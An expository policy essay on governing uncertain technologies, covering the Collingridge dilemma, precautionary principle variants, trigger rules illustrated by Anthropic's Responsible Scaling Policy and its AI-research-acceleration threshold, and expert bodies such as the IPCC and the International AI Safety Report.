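In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product, so control is slow and expensive. In the formula, p becomes clearer while C rises. A ban on mirror bacteria today would mainly affect a few laboratories, whereas strict limits on training AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies.

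Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct later. Henry Smyth had made a similar case in 1949 for holding back on the hydrogen bomb. But a restriction can be hard to correct if it stops the research that might show the technology to be safe. The rules that followed Asilomar avoided this problem because scientists went on to test the danger.

The precautionary principle is meant to help governments act before the evidence is complete. People use the name for several quite different rules.

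| Version | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Threats to health or the environment | People should take precautions before science fully establishes cause and effect, and the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof |
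| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature | The activity should not proceed while people do not fully understand its possible harms |
| Stephen Gardiner's version, 2006 | Realistic threats with unacceptable outcomes, no reliable probabilities, and little to gain from taking the risk | People should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad |

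The Rio version fits the break-even formula well. Under it, governments should not treat an uncertain p as zero, and the words "cost-effective" keep C in the calculation. The World Charter's rule leaves out C. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strict versions forbid every option, because a ban can also cause serious harm that nobody fully understands.

Gardiner avoids this problem by limiting his rule to certain cases. Mirror bacteria arguably qualify, since even their former enthusiasts now expect only small benefits from them. Advanced AI does not obviously qualify, because it might cure diseases or make people much richer. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also excludes Pascal's mugger, but it creates another dispute over which threats are realistic. Roache made the related objection that a version counting only "credible" threats would ignore some unlikely disasters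 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

### How a trigger rule works

A trigger rule lets people agree now on what to do later. It commits a government or company to a stated action if a stated sign of danger appears. Someone who thinks the sign will never appear can accept the rule because they expect it to cost almost nothing. Writing one takes four steps:

1. Choose a sign that should appear before the danger does, such as an AI model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.
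2. Choose a way to measure it, including who runs the test, how often, and what result counts.
3. State the action, such as tighter security or a halt to training.
4. Name an enforcer that can compel the action and does not profit from overlooking the sign.

The sign has to come early enough to leave time for testing and for the action. Suppose the danger would arrive 12 months after the sign, testing takes three months, and building safeguards takes another six. The safeguards would be ready three months early. If technical progress doubled in speed and nothing else changed, the danger would arrive after six months, and the safeguards would be three months late. Nobody can do this calculation for Ting Zhu's proposed checkpoint for mirror life, because the time between the checkpoint and the danger is unknown.

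In September 2023, Anthropic adopted rules under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if one of its AI models reached a certain level of ability. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the existing thresholds or the stricter safeguards were in place.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results of its rules in February. The rules had led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. But the sign that should trigger the safeguards was harder to measure than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but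 the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

That month Anthropic also weakened the action it had committed to take. It had previously promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It replaced this promise with more flexible responses, partly because competitors had not made the same promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider, defends the change on the grounds that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it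 might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the only enforcer was the company that would have been harmed by a pause.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would meet it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also meet it if overall progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seemed likely to bring still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing and better methods normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

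Anthropic has changed this sign repeatedly. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the definition in April and July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating, which is a reasonable distinction. But a company that can redefine the sign may find good reasons to do so just as the sign is about to appear, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company is fixing the definition or avoiding the threshold. Anthropic publishes its changes and needs its board's approval for them, but it would be safer to also apply the old and new definitions side by side for a year, or to give an outside body a veto.

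In this case the suspicion of evasion is fairly weak, because Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. The lateness of the evidence was a greater problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic still judged the threshold unmet, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

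The August judgement was close, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The Indian Express reported that METR's November estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the new estimate did not settle the matter. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless said, in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

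On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted it had not always noticed faster progress in time. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base this on what it had observed from current models.

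A benchmark score reflects research that has already happened, so it can come too late as a warning, and acting on expected progress is a sensible remedy. But much of the appeal of a trigger rule is that people can accept it without agreeing on a forecast, and a trigger that depends on a forecast loses that advantage. Sceptics also have no good way to check Anthropic's decision. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing.

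A better rule might require light measures when a sign is expected and more burdensome ones when it is observed. Most of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold is light compared with a pause. It intends to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, to attempt ambitious security research, and to publish its findings for outside review. It promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, for example if it clearly has a significant lead over its competitors.

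At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed letting regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they find unacceptable. This would provide an enforcer, which the company's own policy lacks.

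### Bodies that report disagreement

Someone has to judge whether a sign has appeared and give officials a range for p. The National Research Council did something like this once, for molecular manufacturing in 2006. A standing body can update its assessment as evidence arrives.

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses the authors. The authors seek agreement through discussion, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability and can set out alternative interpretations. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent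 the science.

Critics say that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. This would be a serious fault in assessing a speculative catastrophe. In the earlier example of nine reassuring experts and one alarmist, the middle estimate of one in 10,000 is too low to justify the $10 billion measure, but the average of about one in 100 is more than enough. Reporting only that most experts consider the catastrophe very unlikely would hide the disagreement that the decision depends on. The body should publish the full range of estimates, with each group's reasons.

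AI already has the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wrote with 95 other experts and the support of 30 countries. It gathers evidence and notes where scientists agree. The first edition came out in January 2025, but the report's leaders soon found annual publication too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced an interim update that year. AI models' scores on the FrontierMath test had risen from about 10 to 25 per cent since the start of the year.

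Bommasani argues that nobody is responsible for building agreement where it does not yet exist. He thinks international AI summits are too political for the job, and he proposes NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. It could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after. (The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI inspired partly by the IPCC.)

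NeurIPS would be a good place to settle some of the technical questions that trigger rules depend on. Bommasani suggests starting with which tests of AI models to trust and which measurements should determine whether a law applies to a model. President Biden's order on AI, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but researchers disagree about whether the amount of computation used in training is a good guide to danger.

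The conference is less suited to estimating the chance of catastrophe. Bommasani acknowledges that it depends heavily on money from AI companies, but thinks it can manage this through rules on conflicts of interest. Its members also know much more about building AI than about how governments, armies or criminals would use it. A panel on catastrophic risk would also need experts on those uses, and should publish each group's estimates separately so that officials can see whether the builders are more or less worried than the other experts.
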